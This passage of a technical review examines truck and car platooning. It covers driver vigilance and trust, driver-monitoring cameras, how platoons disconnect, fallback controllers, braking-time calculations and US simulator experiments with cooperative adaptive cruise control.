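Detection tasks test attention more directly than eye movements do. In Heikoop's simulator experiment, 22 people sat in the third car of a five-car platoon travelling at 120 km/h. The cars were 9 m apart from centre to centre, a headway of about 0.3 seconds, leaving roughly 4 or 5 m between bumpers. Each participant made three 40-minute drives and was told before each one to watch the road and step in if something critical happened. In one drive, that was the only task. In another, participants could also do whatever they liked, including sleep, as long as they felt able to intervene. In the third, they also pressed a button whenever they saw a red car.

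Participants spotted 94.7 percent of the red cars, and the rate did not fall noticeably during the drive. Heikoop took this as evidence against the common view that people are simply bad at monitoring. On the motorway, the Tesla drivers had to press a button for each bridge they passed under, and they detected 88 percent of the bridges. Two drivers detected every bridge, and one detected fewer than half.

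These results are good, but the task was much easier than supervising a platoon. A red car appeared about every 35 seconds, whereas a brake fault might not appear for years. The cars were easy to see, and 59 of the 70 were in the oncoming traffic, where the vehicle in front didn't hide them. Pressing a button is also easier than deciding that the system is braking too gently. Heikoop points out that even a 5.3 percent miss rate would be terrible if every miss caused a crash. There would have been about 82 crashes in 15 hours of driving.

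Participants worried more when they had only the road to watch than when they had something else to do, and they were less distressed when free to choose what to do. Half of those given this choice looked for red cars for at least part of the drive, and some said this helped them stay attentive.

An extra task may help supervising drivers, depending on the task. In a second simulator experiment, Heikoop had people listen to a series of letters and repeat the one they had heard two letters earlier, while describing aloud what they noticed on the road. The harder the mental work, the less they said about the traffic. Looking for red cars keeps a driver's eyes and mind on the road, but remembering letters occupies the mind with something else, much as a phone call does.

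Despite the 94.7 percent figure, Heikoop concludes cautiously that drivers can stay vigilant for at least half an hour, but imperfectly, and that the effort is demanding and stressful. Heikoop advises relieving people of all responsibility for driving unless designers provide suitable displays and a way to monitor the driver's state. Displays alone may not be enough, because in the experiment by Hager and colleagues, continuous information about the platoon made supervision steadier but did not significantly change emergency responses.

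### Trust in the system and in the leader

How closely drivers watch an automated system depends partly on how much they trust it. In the 2017 truck simulator study, drivers trusted both kinds of platooning less than cruise control, and found them less useful and less satisfying. They trusted full automation no less than partial. Hjälmdahl and colleagues report that drivers nevertheless felt more aware of the situation in a platoon, and infer that they may have overestimated their awareness. That inference is doubtful because a high rating may mean something worse. On the same family of scales, drivers gave full automation higher trust ratings, which the researchers treat as agreeing with the finding of lower trust. If the awareness scale runs the same way, drivers were reporting, probably correctly, that they were less aware in a platoon.

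Experience on the road changed drivers' opinions, but not always in the same direction. After up to three weeks of commercial trips on the A9, drivers found platooning safer, more useful and easier than they had expected. They also preferred the shorter gaps, because fewer cars cut in. Eitrheim and colleagues describe an American trial on a public highway in which nine truck drivers using CACC were fairly satisfied with it (5.6 out of 7), but wanted to drive manually in heavy traffic, at low speed and on hills.

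The Norwegian drivers were less enthusiastic about platooning after the trip than before it. On a scale from −2 to +2, their ratings of its usefulness to themselves fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to between −0.2 and 0. Two of the three had expected it to improve safety and no longer did. The ratings they gave during breaks rose as the trip went on, perhaps because the ice they had feared never came. With only three drivers, these ratings are better treated as individual opinions than as a measurement. The trucks also had only ACC, so the trial tested the experience of driving in a convoy more than it tested the radio link.

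Of the three drivers, the one who led for most of that trip trusted the truck behind him to brake and found leading easier as time went on. But after about 20 minutes as a follower, at nightfall on a difficult road, he refused to follow again. Trusting the system to brake the truck behind is evidently different from trusting it to brake one's own.

On the A9, one driver explained why he felt slightly less alert in the second truck: "You trust your colleague but you're still alert." He was relying on a person he knew as well as on the technology. A driver behind an automated leader would need another basis for trust, and might trust the leader too little or, after enough uneventful trips, too much.

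The older evidence gives little indication of which is more likely. The A9 and Norwegian trials had human leaders, the Tesla followed an ordinary car, and the truck simulator used a scripted vehicle. The instructions for Heikoop's simulated platoon did describe every vehicle, including the leader, as highly automated. But nobody in that experiment followed a human leader, so it cannot show whether an automated one makes people watch more or less carefully.

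### Monitoring the driver

If drivers can't be relied on to stay alert, a camera could monitor their eyes and trigger a warning when they close or wander. Heikoop's experiment shows difficulties with this, although he used an eye tracker only for research and not to warn drivers. The tracker stood in front of the driver, as a camera in a production vehicle would, and often failed to detect their eyes. Data were missing 42 percent of the time when people were only watching the road. That rose to 63 percent when they could do as they liked, probably because they turned away to eat, read or use their phones, so the tracker was least reliable when monitoring was most needed. Missing data distinguished the conditions better than eye closure did, so a monitoring system should probably treat a face it can't find as a warning sign.

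Heikoop recommended head-mounted eye trackers for future research. Castritius and colleagues used these on the A9, but sunlight and vibration still degraded the data, and they had to discard 211 of 495 recordings of trucks linking up or separating. Cameras may well have improved since then, but commercial drivers are unlikely to accept wearing special glasses for a whole shift.

Even a perfect camera would mostly measure whether the driver's eyes are open and pointing forwards. By that standard, the following drivers on the A9 did as well as they did when driving alone. Regular glances at the mirrors, the neighbouring lane and any video from the leader might be a better sign of attention for someone 10 m behind a trailer, but a system that counts every look away from the windscreen as distraction would penalise them.

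## How a platoon disconnects

Disconnection is the end of linked control between two vehicles. In a planned disconnection, the system can widen the gap before it returns control to the driver. If the radio data stop suddenly, the vehicles are still close together, and the following vehicle has to drop back without those data.

### What ends a platoon

ENSEMBLE's plans for its support function, in which every truck has a responsible driver, cover most of the likely causes of disconnection. The simplest is a driver choosing to leave by pressing a leave button or the brake pedal, which starts the procedure from any position in the platoon. Willemsen and colleagues also expect some drivers to steer out without pressing anything, to take an exit or go faster than the platoon, because that is close to how people drive today. The departing truck and the one behind it then each detect that they are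 no longer following the truck that was ahead of them, and disconnect.

When a car cuts into a platoon, the truck behind the car stays connected by radio but drops back under ordinary ACC, using only its own sensors. If the car leaves before the truck has reached its normal ACC distance, the truck closes up again. If the car stays, the next step depends on the manufacturer. In a tunnel, however, where satellite positioning fails, a cut-in splits the platoon in two.

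The system first warns the driver if radio messages are lost, a sensor degrades or the position is inaccurate, and it may also lengthen the gap. If too many messages are lost, the truck separates from the neighbour it has lost contact with. Emergency braking also ends the platoon, and each truck then continues alone until its driver chooses to resume platooning.

When conditions no longer suit platooning, ENSEMBLE relies on the drivers to leave the platoon, but a Level 4 leader's software would have to start disconnecting itself. It could do this well before a limit marked on its map, such as the end of an approved route, but sudden fog might give it only seconds. When a leader leaves an ENSEMBLE platoon, the first following truck becomes the new leader and a display informs its driver. Drivers accept such changes of role in advance by switching the platooning function on. A driver who had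 been following a driverless truck could therefore end up leading the trucks behind.

In ENSEMBLE's autonomous function, a split can be more disruptive. A driverless following truck has to stop if it cannot drive alone. A following truck with a driver can continue if the driver is ready to take over.

### A planned disconnection

For the last truck in an ENSEMBLE platoon, leaving takes four steps:

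1. **Request:** the driver presses the button or the brake, and the truck broadcasts that it is leaving.
2. **Opening the gap:** the system drops back if the truck needs more room.
3. **Confirmation:** the truck sends a message that it is ready to separate.
4. **Return of control:** the platooning link closes, and a display informs the driver that platooning support has ended.

A truck in the middle has to separate from both neighbours at the same time. The truck behind it may also open a gap, and sends its own confirmation. The driver in the middle then changes lanes, and the remaining trucks can close up.

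Mascalchi and colleagues limit how fast these gaps may open. A truck may decelerate at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared and drive no more than 10 km/h slower than the lead vehicle. Without such limits, several gaps opening together could force the last truck to slow sharply in front of other traffic.

ENSEMBLE's trucks already drive about 1.5 seconds apart, so step 2 is optional for them, but trucks that drive closer together would need it. A truck 10 m behind another at 80 km/h must drop back another 23 m to reach a 1.5-second gap. Within ENSEMBLE's limits, that takes about 14 seconds if the truck speeds up again as gently as it slowed down.

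The Dutch research institute TNO built a delay of this length into its "virtual tow bar", a system designed to steer and to keep a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds behind a human-driven vehicle. Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema accept in *Transition of Control* that a driver this close cannot act as a backup if the system fails. They tested the handover with 16 people in a moving simulator, behind a car travelling at about 100 km/h.

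The drivers could switch the system off with a button or by touching the brake, but neither returned control immediately. The system first widened the gap over 10 or 15 seconds, depending on the trial, until the car was between 0.6 and 2 seconds behind the leader. A sound then signalled the handover, and the system faded out its control over one second. In some trials a five-second countdown came first, so the procedure took up to 20 seconds.

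At 100 km/h, a 0.3-second gap is about 8 m. Under the scheme, no driver has to take over at that distance as long as the automation keeps working for another 10 to 20 seconds after the driver decides to leave. TNO tested only disconnections that the driver started, with no failures.

TNO's design also changes what the brake pedal does. A driver who touches the brake because something looks wrong starts a procedure that lasts at least ten seconds, whereas in ENSEMBLE braking overrides the system, as it does with ordinary ACC.

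Even a generous gap doesn't ensure that the driver is ready to take over. The handover was timed, and just after it, drivers reacted more slowly to braking ahead than they did after driving by hand. In quite a few runs, drivers switched the system back on right after switching it off, and in one run the driver lost control of the car at the handover.

### When the link fails suddenly

A following vehicle can detect a lost link only from the absence of messages. ENSEMBLE's trucks send a message every 50 milliseconds and treat the link as lost after 150 milliseconds without one. At 80 km/h, a truck travels about 3 m in that time.

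A vehicle using CACC then has to fall back to ACC, which responds more slowly to braking ahead. At first it still has the short gap that CACC allowed. A car 0.6 seconds behind another at 100 km/h has to add 17 m to reach a 1.2-second gap, which would take 11 to 12 seconds within ENSEMBLE's limits. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard during that time, the follower responds more slowly than it would under CACC, and its gap is still shorter than 1.2 seconds.

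ENSEMBLE avoids most of this problem by keeping an ACC gap from the start, but the actual gap may still shrink to 0.8 seconds for a time, for example while the truck ahead is slowing. When the link fails, the truck separates from the one it has lost contact with. A display notifies the driver and, if necessary, shows an instruction to take manual control of the truck's speed.

The support function's braking limit of 3.5 metres per second squared applies until the system has completed a collision warning. After that, manufacturers may choose to let the truck brake harder if at least one more sensor confirms the danger. If the function doesn't brake harder, the driver has to supply the extra braking, unless the truck's separate emergency braking system does so first.

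At a gap of about 1.5 seconds, the driver has to start braking within roughly that time, unless the truck has already slowed considerably by itself. Losing the radio link makes this harder, because the early collision warning depends on it. The driver then has to rely on a later warning from the truck's own sensors, or on seeing the danger.

ENSEMBLE's tests with seven makes of truck also highlighted that a request to split can be lost without warning. A truck can miss two messages in a row without treating the link as lost, but the sending truck may include some information in only one message. Mascalchi and colleagues suggest repeating such information over several messages. In a stress test with eight trucks, two manufacturers' equipment also had trouble sustaining 20 messages a second.

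### A state machine for poor communication

Radio links often lose a few messages and then recover, so it would be wasteful to break up the platoon every time. *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance*, by Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann, proposes handling these outages with a state machine, which is a set of operating modes with rules for moving between them.

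Each following vehicle monitors two links, one to the vehicle directly ahead and one to the leader. It rates each link good, fair or poor based on how many messages in a row it has missed. Messages are due every 100 milliseconds, so with thresholds of 3 and 6, for example, a link becomes fair after 300 milliseconds without a message and poor after 600.

The two links together determine the vehicle's state. The gaps below are those in the main simulations, at 100 km/h.

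| State | Link to the vehicle ahead | Link to the leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Good | Good | 5 m |
| Platoon with a wider gap | Good | Fair | 6.25 m |
| CACC | Good | Poor | 16 m (0.5 seconds plus 2 m) |
| CACC with a wider gap | Fair | Any | 20 m |
| ACC | Poor | Any | 35 m (1.2 seconds plus 2 m) |

The platoon states become unusable first because they need data from the leader. The two states with wider gaps let the vehicle adjust gently before it switches controllers. The vehicle checks the links ten times a second and shortens its gap again when they improve. If it is returning from ACC, it first enters the CACC state with the wider gap.

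In one simulated run with thresholds of 4 and 6, the last of seven vehicles lost good contact with the leader and started to widen its gap towards 16 m. About ten seconds later the link had improved to fair, so the vehicle began to close up, and eight seconds after that it was 6.25 m from the vehicle ahead. It stayed there for five seconds before the link became poor again and it dropped back. The vehicles nearer the front had better links and could stay close together.

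Hasan and colleagues surrounded the platoon with 400 other vehicles to crowd the radio channel, and made the leader repeatedly speed up and slow down. When every follower kept a 5 m gap regardless of how well its radio links worked, the last one crashed in three of five runs. With the state machine, no vehicles crashed in this test at any of the 13 pairs of thresholds.

Emergency braking was harder. The leader braked at 8 metres per second squared, and each follower braked fully as soon as it received the message. Even with the state machine, vehicles crashed with 7 of the 13 pairs of thresholds. Longer gaps in the closest state did not reliably prevent collisions, partly because radio signals weaken with distance.

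Hasan and colleagues reduced collisions by coordinating the braking. The last vehicle brakes fully at once, while the others brake gently until an agreed moment, when they all brake fully. In 65 runs with shorter gaps than researchers usually recommend, this method had one collision, while immediate full braking had collisions in 44 runs.

However, waiting increases the leader's stopping distance, from 61 to 79 m with the longer of the two waiting times, 1.12 seconds. An automated leader could avoid a stationary car 70 m ahead by braking fully at once, but would hit the car if it waited that long for the vehicles behind.

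The state machine has no takeover state and doesn't depend on a driver's response. This suits the fully automated vehicles it was designed for, but it would work badly for a driver supervising a Level 1 or 2 system. At 100 km/h, a vehicle covers a 5 m gap in 0.18 seconds, which is far too short for anyone to correct a mistake. The target gap can also change several times a minute, so a driver would struggle to tell a normal adjustment from a fault.

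The last state may also be less dependable on the road than in the simulation. The simulated ACC was string stable at 1.2 seconds, but Gunter and colleagues found that all seven production cars they tested were string unstable.

### A fallback that uses only lidar

Ordinary ACC needs accurate timing as well as a working sensor, because it calculates the speed of the vehicle ahead from changes in distance over time. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (Sabry, Del Re and colleagues, 2025) proposes a controller for cases where the timing may fail too. It takes over when radio data about the leader's speed are missing or late, and uses only the distance measured by lidar and the car's own speed.

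The controller first calculates how far back the car should be. With the settings in the tests, at speeds above 20 km/h, this comes to:

target distance = 6 m + 1.4 seconds × own speed

At 70 km/h the target is 33 m. The controller compares this with the measured distance and adjusts the vehicle's speed according to the error. A cosine formula keeps the response very weak when the error is small, so the ride is smooth. If the distance shrinks by 0.3 m or more between two readings, the controller treats this as emergency braking. It sets the error to −3 m, whatever the real value, and uses a steeper formula that brakes about two and a half times as hard as the usual one would for that error. A multiplier then strengthens the braking further.

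Sabry and colleagues tested the controller in the driving simulator CARLA. Two cars started 7 m apart and drove about 650 m before the leader braked at 6 m/s². The researchers repeated the test with a conventional controller that uses the leader's speed. The table gives the gap between the cars after they stopped.

| Speed | Lidar fallback | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.8 m | 7.9 m |
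| 50 km/h | 4.0 m | 1.2 m |
| 70 km/h | 2.3 m | Crash |
| 90 km/h | Crash | Crash |

The fallback did better than the conventional controller at the higher speeds despite having less information, and its crash at 90 km/h was less severe. But a controller that receives the leader's speed should not do worse than one that doesn't, so the conventional controller was probably poorly tuned for emergencies, and the comparison is only modest evidence for the fallback.

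A bigger limitation is that the following car used the fallback controller for the whole drive. The test therefore left out the most dangerous moment in a sudden disconnection, when a car following closely loses its radio data and has to switch controllers.

In the crash at 90 km/h, the car must have been too close to the leader, or braked too late or too gently. At the target distance for that speed, 41 m, a car that can brake as hard as the leader can start braking 1.6 seconds later and still stop in time. Trucks in Europe typically platoon at around 80 km/h, which is between the highest speed at which the car avoided a crash and the speed at which it crashed.

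The controller is only partly independent of time, although Sabry and colleagues describe it as independent. Its threshold for hard braking, a change of 0.3 m per reading, corresponds to a closing speed of 6 metres per second at 20 readings a second. If a fault halved the number of readings, the threshold would correspond to 3 metres per second, and the controller would brake hard in milder situations. The mathematical analysis establishes stability only under some conditions, and Sabry and colleagues say it needs more work.

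They place the fallback between ACC and automatic emergency braking and give the driver no role. At 90 km/h, however, the fallback alone would not have prevented the crash. The leader in that test took about four seconds to stop, so a driver acting as the backup would have had to realise well before then that their own car was braking too weakly.

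## How much time the driver has to brake

A supervising driver has to brake when the leader slows and the following vehicle does not slow enough in response. How much time the driver has depends on the gap, the speed and how hard each vehicle can brake. At platoon distances, this time is often shorter than people need to respond.

### The latest moment to brake

This calculation is original but uses only the standard equations for constant acceleration. Two vehicles travel at the same speed v with a gap d between them. At time zero the leader starts to brake with deceleration a_L. The following vehicle keeps its speed until its driver brakes, then slows at a_F. Each vehicle reaches its full deceleration as soon as it starts to brake, and neither vehicle steers.

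If the driver never brakes, the leader falls back towards the follower by ½ × a_L × t² in t seconds. The vehicles touch when this equals the gap:

time to contact = √(2d / a_L)

The formula holds while the leader is still moving, as it is in all the examples below. It does not include speed, so at a given distance the vehicles collide just as soon at 60 km/h as at 100 km/h.

The driver has to brake well before that moment, because the follower is already going faster than the leader and needs room to lose the difference. After T seconds, the vehicles are closing at a_L × T. If the follower then brakes harder than the leader, the gap shrinks until the two speeds match. The driver has just avoided a crash if the gap reaches zero at that moment, which gives:

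latest start = √(2d × (a_F − a_L) / (a_L × a_F))

If the leader stops before the speeds match, the gap keeps shrinking until the follower stops too. The limit then depends on the two stopping distances:

latest start = (d + v²/2a_L − v²/2a_F) / v

When both vehicles brake equally hard, the stopping distances cancel out and the limit is d/v, the time gap.

Comparing stopping distances alone can overstate how long the driver has to brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which examines a similar formula for safe following distances, explains that a follower with better brakes can stop behind the leader in the calculation even though it would have been ahead of the leader at some point on the way. For example, if both vehicles are travelling at 80 km/h, 10 m apart, and the leader brakes at 2 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s², stopping distances alone would allow the driver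 4.6 seconds before braking. A driver who waited that long would hit the leader after 3.2 seconds.

### Ten metres at 80 km/h

The table uses the speed, the 10 m gap and the three braking strengths from the experiment by Hager and colleagues, in which the platoon link failed just as an automated leader braked. It also gives figures for a 1.5-second (33 m) gap. A good car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s². DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, measured an average deceleration of about 6 m/s² when a modern 38.5-tonne articulated truck braked from 80 km/h. The last column assumes a truck that can brake at only 5 m/s².

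| Gap | Leader brakes at | Contact if the follower never brakes | Latest start, follower brakes at 8 m/s² | Latest start, follower brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2 m/s² | 3.2 s | 2.7 s | 2.4 s |
| 10 m | 4 m/s² | 2.2 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 s |
| 10 m | 6 m/s² | 1.8 s | 0.9 s | 0.1 s |
| 33 m | 2 m/s² | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.5 s |
| 33 m | 4 m/s² | 4.1 s | 2.9 s | 2.1 s |
| 33 m | 6 m/s² | 3.3 s | 2.0 s | 1.1 s |

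When the leader brakes hard, a car driver 10 m behind has 0.9 seconds to start braking. The gap is still 7.5 m at the end of that time, so a driver who waits until the leader looks alarmingly close brakes too late. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the leader at a speed difference of 39 km/h.

At this distance, small differences in braking strength greatly change how much time the driver has. When the leader brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind has 0.9 seconds to start braking if the follower can brake at 8 m/s², 0.45 seconds if it can brake at 6, and 0.1 seconds if it can brake at 5. Below about 4.8 m/s², the follower crashes even if its driver brakes at the same instant as the leader. This supports the SARTRE project's plan to put heavy vehicles ahead of light ones, and it explains why ENSEMBLE's lack of a reliable estimate of braking strength was such an obstacle to short gaps.

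The vehicles may also start at different speeds. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic with Robust Model Predictive Control-based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) gives an example in which the leader travels at 15 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², while the follower travels at 18 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². The follower needs 12 m more than the leader to stop, excluding response time. A vehicle closing up to join a platoon is also travelling faster than the vehicle ahead.

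### What automatic braking adds

The figures so far assume that the following vehicle does not brake by itself. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017), the simulated CACC braked at 0.4 g, about 3.9 m/s². If a follower 10 m behind brakes this hard from the moment the leader starts to brake at 6 m/s², and the driver does nothing, the vehicles collide after 3.1 seconds instead of 1.8. If the follower can brake at 8 m/s², the driver can avoid the collision by braking fully within 2.2 seconds, instead of 0.9. The simulated system started braking a tenth of a second after the leader, which would reduce the 3.1 and 2.2 second figures by about 0.2 seconds each.

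With the leader braking at 4 m/s², the follower needs no help and stops almost 9 m behind.

Automatic braking gives the driver much less extra time when the vehicle has weak brakes. For the truck that can brake at only 5 m/s², the time rises by 0.3 seconds, from 0.1 to 0.4, because the system is already using most of the truck's braking power and the driver can add little.

The calculation gives a better result for ENSEMBLE's support function, which keeps a gap of about 1.5 seconds. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the following truck brakes at the function's limit of 3.5 m/s² as soon as the leader does, the truck stops about 4 m behind the leader without any help from the driver. But a delay of 0.2 seconds uses up those 4 m. The truck can start braking within that time if it uses the radio link, but probably not if it depends on its own sensors.

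Ordinary automatic emergency braking can't be relied on to prevent a collision either. It acts on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. According to slides by Seiniger (2021) on the rules for these systems, regulators can require them to brake only when the time to collision falls below about one second for cars and two for trucks. In the example with hard braking and a 10 m gap, a car reaches the one-second threshold about 1.1 seconds after the leader starts to brake, which is later than the 0.9-second limit. Braking at 8 m/s² from then on would still cut the speed difference at impact from 39 to about 14 km/h. A truck would reach its two-second threshold after 0.7 seconds, but this is also too late with brakes of 5 or 6 m/s².

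### How quickly drivers brake

Brake response time is usually the time from the appearance of a hazard, such as the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, until the driver starts to brake. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) discusses a much-cited review that estimated it at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when drivers fully expect the event, 1.25 seconds for common but unexpected events such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for real surprises. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object in the road.

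By these figures, a driver who expects the leader to brake can just meet the 0.9-second limit, but an average driver who doesn't expect it is too slow. Moderate braking at 4 m/s² leaves a car driver 1.6 seconds, which is enough for the average driver. But many drivers are slower than average, so the average is a poor basis for safety. American road designers use 2.5 seconds, which exceeds the 90th percentile of drivers, according to *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021). The only limit in the table for a 10 m gap that is longer than 2.5 seconds is the one for a car behind a gently braking leader.

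Distraction adds little to drivers' reaction time in most experiments. In *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving*, drivers took 0.94 seconds on average to react without distraction and 1.07 seconds with a mental task. *A Comparative Study of Accident Risk Related to Speech-Based and Handheld Texting* found that texting on a handheld phone added 0.09 to 0.15 seconds when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The type of phone task made a larger difference in *Staying Connected on the Road*, where responses averaged 1.16 seconds with text-based tasks and 0.92 seconds with image-based ones.

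These averages probably understate the risk in a platoon. A tenth of a second is 11 percent of a 0.9-second limit and more than the whole limit for the weaker truck. A driver who is looking away when the leader brakes may also not start to respond until that glance ends. In 11 of the real crashes and near-crashes that Markkula and colleagues collected, the driver had not looked back at the road by the time of impact or the most critical moment.

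Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, make a similar braking calculation for motorway traffic at 130 km/h. They assume that drivers take 2.5 seconds to react without help and 0.75 seconds after a warning, plus the time the system needs to detect the braking or send the message. Every vehicle can brake at 9 m/s², so a driver directly behind the braking vehicle must start braking within the time gap to avoid a crash. Even a warned driver would therefore crash with a time gap of 0.45 seconds, which is 10 m at 80 km/h.

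The model also includes chains of vehicles, in which delays add up from driver to driver, similar to those in a line of ACC cars. Two unaided drivers who each need 2.5 seconds have a combined delay of 5 seconds. Delays would also add up in a platoon of supervising drivers if all the links failed and the automation did not brake. A radio warning from the first vehicle avoids the accumulated delay if it reaches everyone.

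Drivers in platoon experiments have generally reacted more slowly than the figures for alert drivers suggest. In the Federal Highway Administration study, group average reaction times ranged from 1.9 to 3.0 seconds, measured from when the leader braked.

### Urgency makes drivers faster

Markkula and colleagues argue that a fixed response time is a misleading simplification. They analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses, and found that braking depended strongly on looming, the rate at which the image of the vehicle ahead grows relative to the image's current size. This rate is roughly one divided by the time to collision.

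Drivers watching the road seldom braked before looming reached 0.2 per second, equivalent to a time to collision of about 5 seconds, and two thirds braked within one second after that. When drivers looked back at the road after the threshold had passed, they braked 0.42 seconds later on average. The recordings include only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked early enough to avoid both. To address this, Markkula and colleagues used their results to predict average response times in four simulator studies without this selection, and the predictions explained 73 percent of the variation.

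In the worked example, a longer gap helps less than it seems to, because looming takes longer to reach the threshold. Behind a leader braking at 6 m/s², it does so after 0.3 seconds at 10 m and after 1.0 second at 33 m. A car driver then has about 0.6 seconds left at the shorter gap and just under 1.0 at the longer one. The longer gap adds 1.1 seconds to the limit, but more than half of that extra time passes before the danger is obvious. The texting study found a similar pattern, with responses half a second slower for each extra second of initial time gap. Brake lights or an alarm sent by radio could give the driver that lost time back, because neither depends on looming.

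### When real drivers and brakes meet the limit

de Winter, Saffarian and Senders (2022), in *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, came close to testing the calculation directly. Twelve people in a fixed simulator followed a car at 96 km/h, knowing that it would brake from time to time. In the hardest case the gap was 13.4 m, or 0.5 seconds, and the leader slowed to 48 km/h at 6.5 m/s². The participants' car could brake at about 10 m/s². Adjusted for a leader that slows without stopping, the calculation gives a latest start of about 1.4 seconds.

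Even these alert drivers crashed in 16 percent of such trials when the brake lights worked and in 30 percent when they didn't. In another set of trials without brake lights, the screens went blank for 0.4 seconds as the leader began to brake, and drivers had to wait for the picture to return. After this delay, about as long as a glance at the speedometer, they crashed 67 percent of the time. When the leader braked gently, drivers could make up for a 2-second blank by braking harder, but in the hardest case they were already braking as hard as the car could.

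Drivers do worse than the calculation allows partly because braking takes time to build up. If deceleration rises evenly to its maximum over half a second, the effect is about the same as starting at full braking a quarter of a second later. Markkula and colleagues found that trucks and buses built up braking more slowly than cars and reached lower maximum deceleration. The calculation also leaves out steering, so it understates a driver's chance of avoiding a collision when there is a free lane to swerve into. But drivers steered without braking in only 4 of the 323 events that Markkula and colleagues analysed.

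Road data also show that the danger can keep rising after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers from Level 2 systems in ordinary traffic. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, although many had begun to press the brake pedal while the system was still on.

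Most of the drivers also braked at well below 8 m/s². In the cases that reviewers classed as rapid closing, the median peak deceleration in the first three seconds was 3.3 m/s², and only 17 percent of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Many may not have needed to brake harder. But a driver who braked at 3.3 m/s² while following 10 m behind a leader braking at 6 m/s² would crash however early they started.

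## Emergency braking experiments with cooperative cruise control

Much of the evidence on crashes under CACC comes from four simulator experiments for the US Federal Highway Administration, which published them in 2016 and 2017. The experiments are old and the lead vehicles' behavior was scripted, but three of the four tested the main problem in the braking calculation, where the following car brakes automatically but not hard enough, and the driver has to supply the remaining braking.

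Those three experiments used much the same emergency. Participants drove at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a lane reserved for CACC cars and separated by barriers from the rest of the motorway. They steered, and in most groups the system kept a gap of 1.1 seconds, or about 34 m. Five minutes into the drive, another car merged from a ramp directly in front of them, halving the gap until the system restored it. After that, little happened for 15 to 25 minutes.

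Then, out of the participant's sight, a car sped down a ramp, cut in ahead of the leader and overturned. The leader braked at 1 g (9.8 m/s²), about as hard as a car can. A tenth of a second later, the other CACC cars began braking automatically at 0.4 g. The cars ahead of the participant soon increased this to 1 g, as if their drivers had taken over. But the participant's car never braked harder than 0.4 g unless the participant pressed the brake pedal.

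### Following by hand and with CACC

In the first experiment, the Federal Highway Administration asked 12 of the 49 participants to keep the 1.1-second gap manually, with the help of a coloured display, and gave the other 37 CACC. The manual group and 13 of the CACC drivers experienced the emergency. Five of the 11 manual drivers in the crash table hit the car ahead, compared with one of the 13 CACC drivers. The CACC driver who crashed never tried to brake and drove through three of the vehicles ahead. One chapter of the agency's *Summary Report* (2017) gives the number of CACC drivers in the emergency as 12, but the participant and crash tables in the full report both list 13.

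The evidence that CACC reduced crashes is weaker than the published statistics suggest. The full report gives a p-value below 0.02 for this difference, using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups. Recalculating from the same counts gives about 0.05 for a one-sided test and 0.06 for a two-sided test. The one-sided result means that if CACC had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in 20.

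The Federal Highway Administration attributes the CACC drivers' avoidance of crashes to the automatic braking at 0.4 g, because the drivers themselves did not react faster. Their braking times did not differ significantly from those of the manual drivers, who if anything pressed the pedal down more quickly.

A scripting error also made the event easier than intended. The car ahead braked at 0.4 g for 1.9 seconds instead of one before increasing to 1 g. If the participant's car could brake at 8 m/s², the braking calculation gives a CACC driver about 5 seconds to start braking and a manual driver less than 2. The same error delayed the brake lights of the car ahead, so at first the manual drivers could see only that it was getting closer. The CACC drivers heard four loud beeps as soon as their car began to slow.

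The manual drivers may also have been more distracted. They looked out of the car about 85 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the CACC drivers, mainly because the manual drivers kept checking the gap display. The researchers had expected them to stop needing the display after a few minutes.

### Workload, distraction and trust

Drivers with CACC rated their workload significantly lower than manual drivers did. The gap display may explain part of this difference too. A fault in the simulator's steering made the task harder than ordinary driving, because everyone had to keep correcting the car's path.

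The CACC drivers were somewhat more likely than the manual drivers to do something else at the wheel (estimated probability 0.52 versus 0.36), but the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Most of those who did listened to the radio, although a few talked, sang or texted, and by the end one was listening to a video on a smartphone.

The researchers also tried to measure alertness from skin conductance, eyelid opening and pupil size. They had to discard 69 percent of the eyelid readings, and the skin measurements were too noisy to be useful. Pupils were smaller later in the drive in every group, which suggests that drivers became less alert with or without CACC.

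The researchers assessed trust by what drivers did when the car from the ramp halved their gap. Every manual driver braked, but only one CACC driver did. The Federal Highway Administration interpreted this as considerable but not excessive trust, because all but one of the CACC drivers responded appropriately in the later emergency. However, the researchers had told the CACC drivers to let the system accelerate and brake up to a limit, so those who didn't brake may only have been following instructions.

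### When the link failed

For another group of 12 CACC drivers, the system lost both its radio link and its tracking of the car ahead. The alarm sounded, and the drivers had to control their speed themselves, but none of them crashed.

This is reassuring only for mild events. The cars ahead braked at 0.4 g and slowed only to 55 mph. If the participant's car had stayed at 70 mph, it would have hit the car ahead after about 6 seconds, and the driver could have waited more than 5 seconds before braking firmly and still avoided a crash. Even for an event this mild, 12 drivers are too few to rule out a crash rate of around 20 percent.

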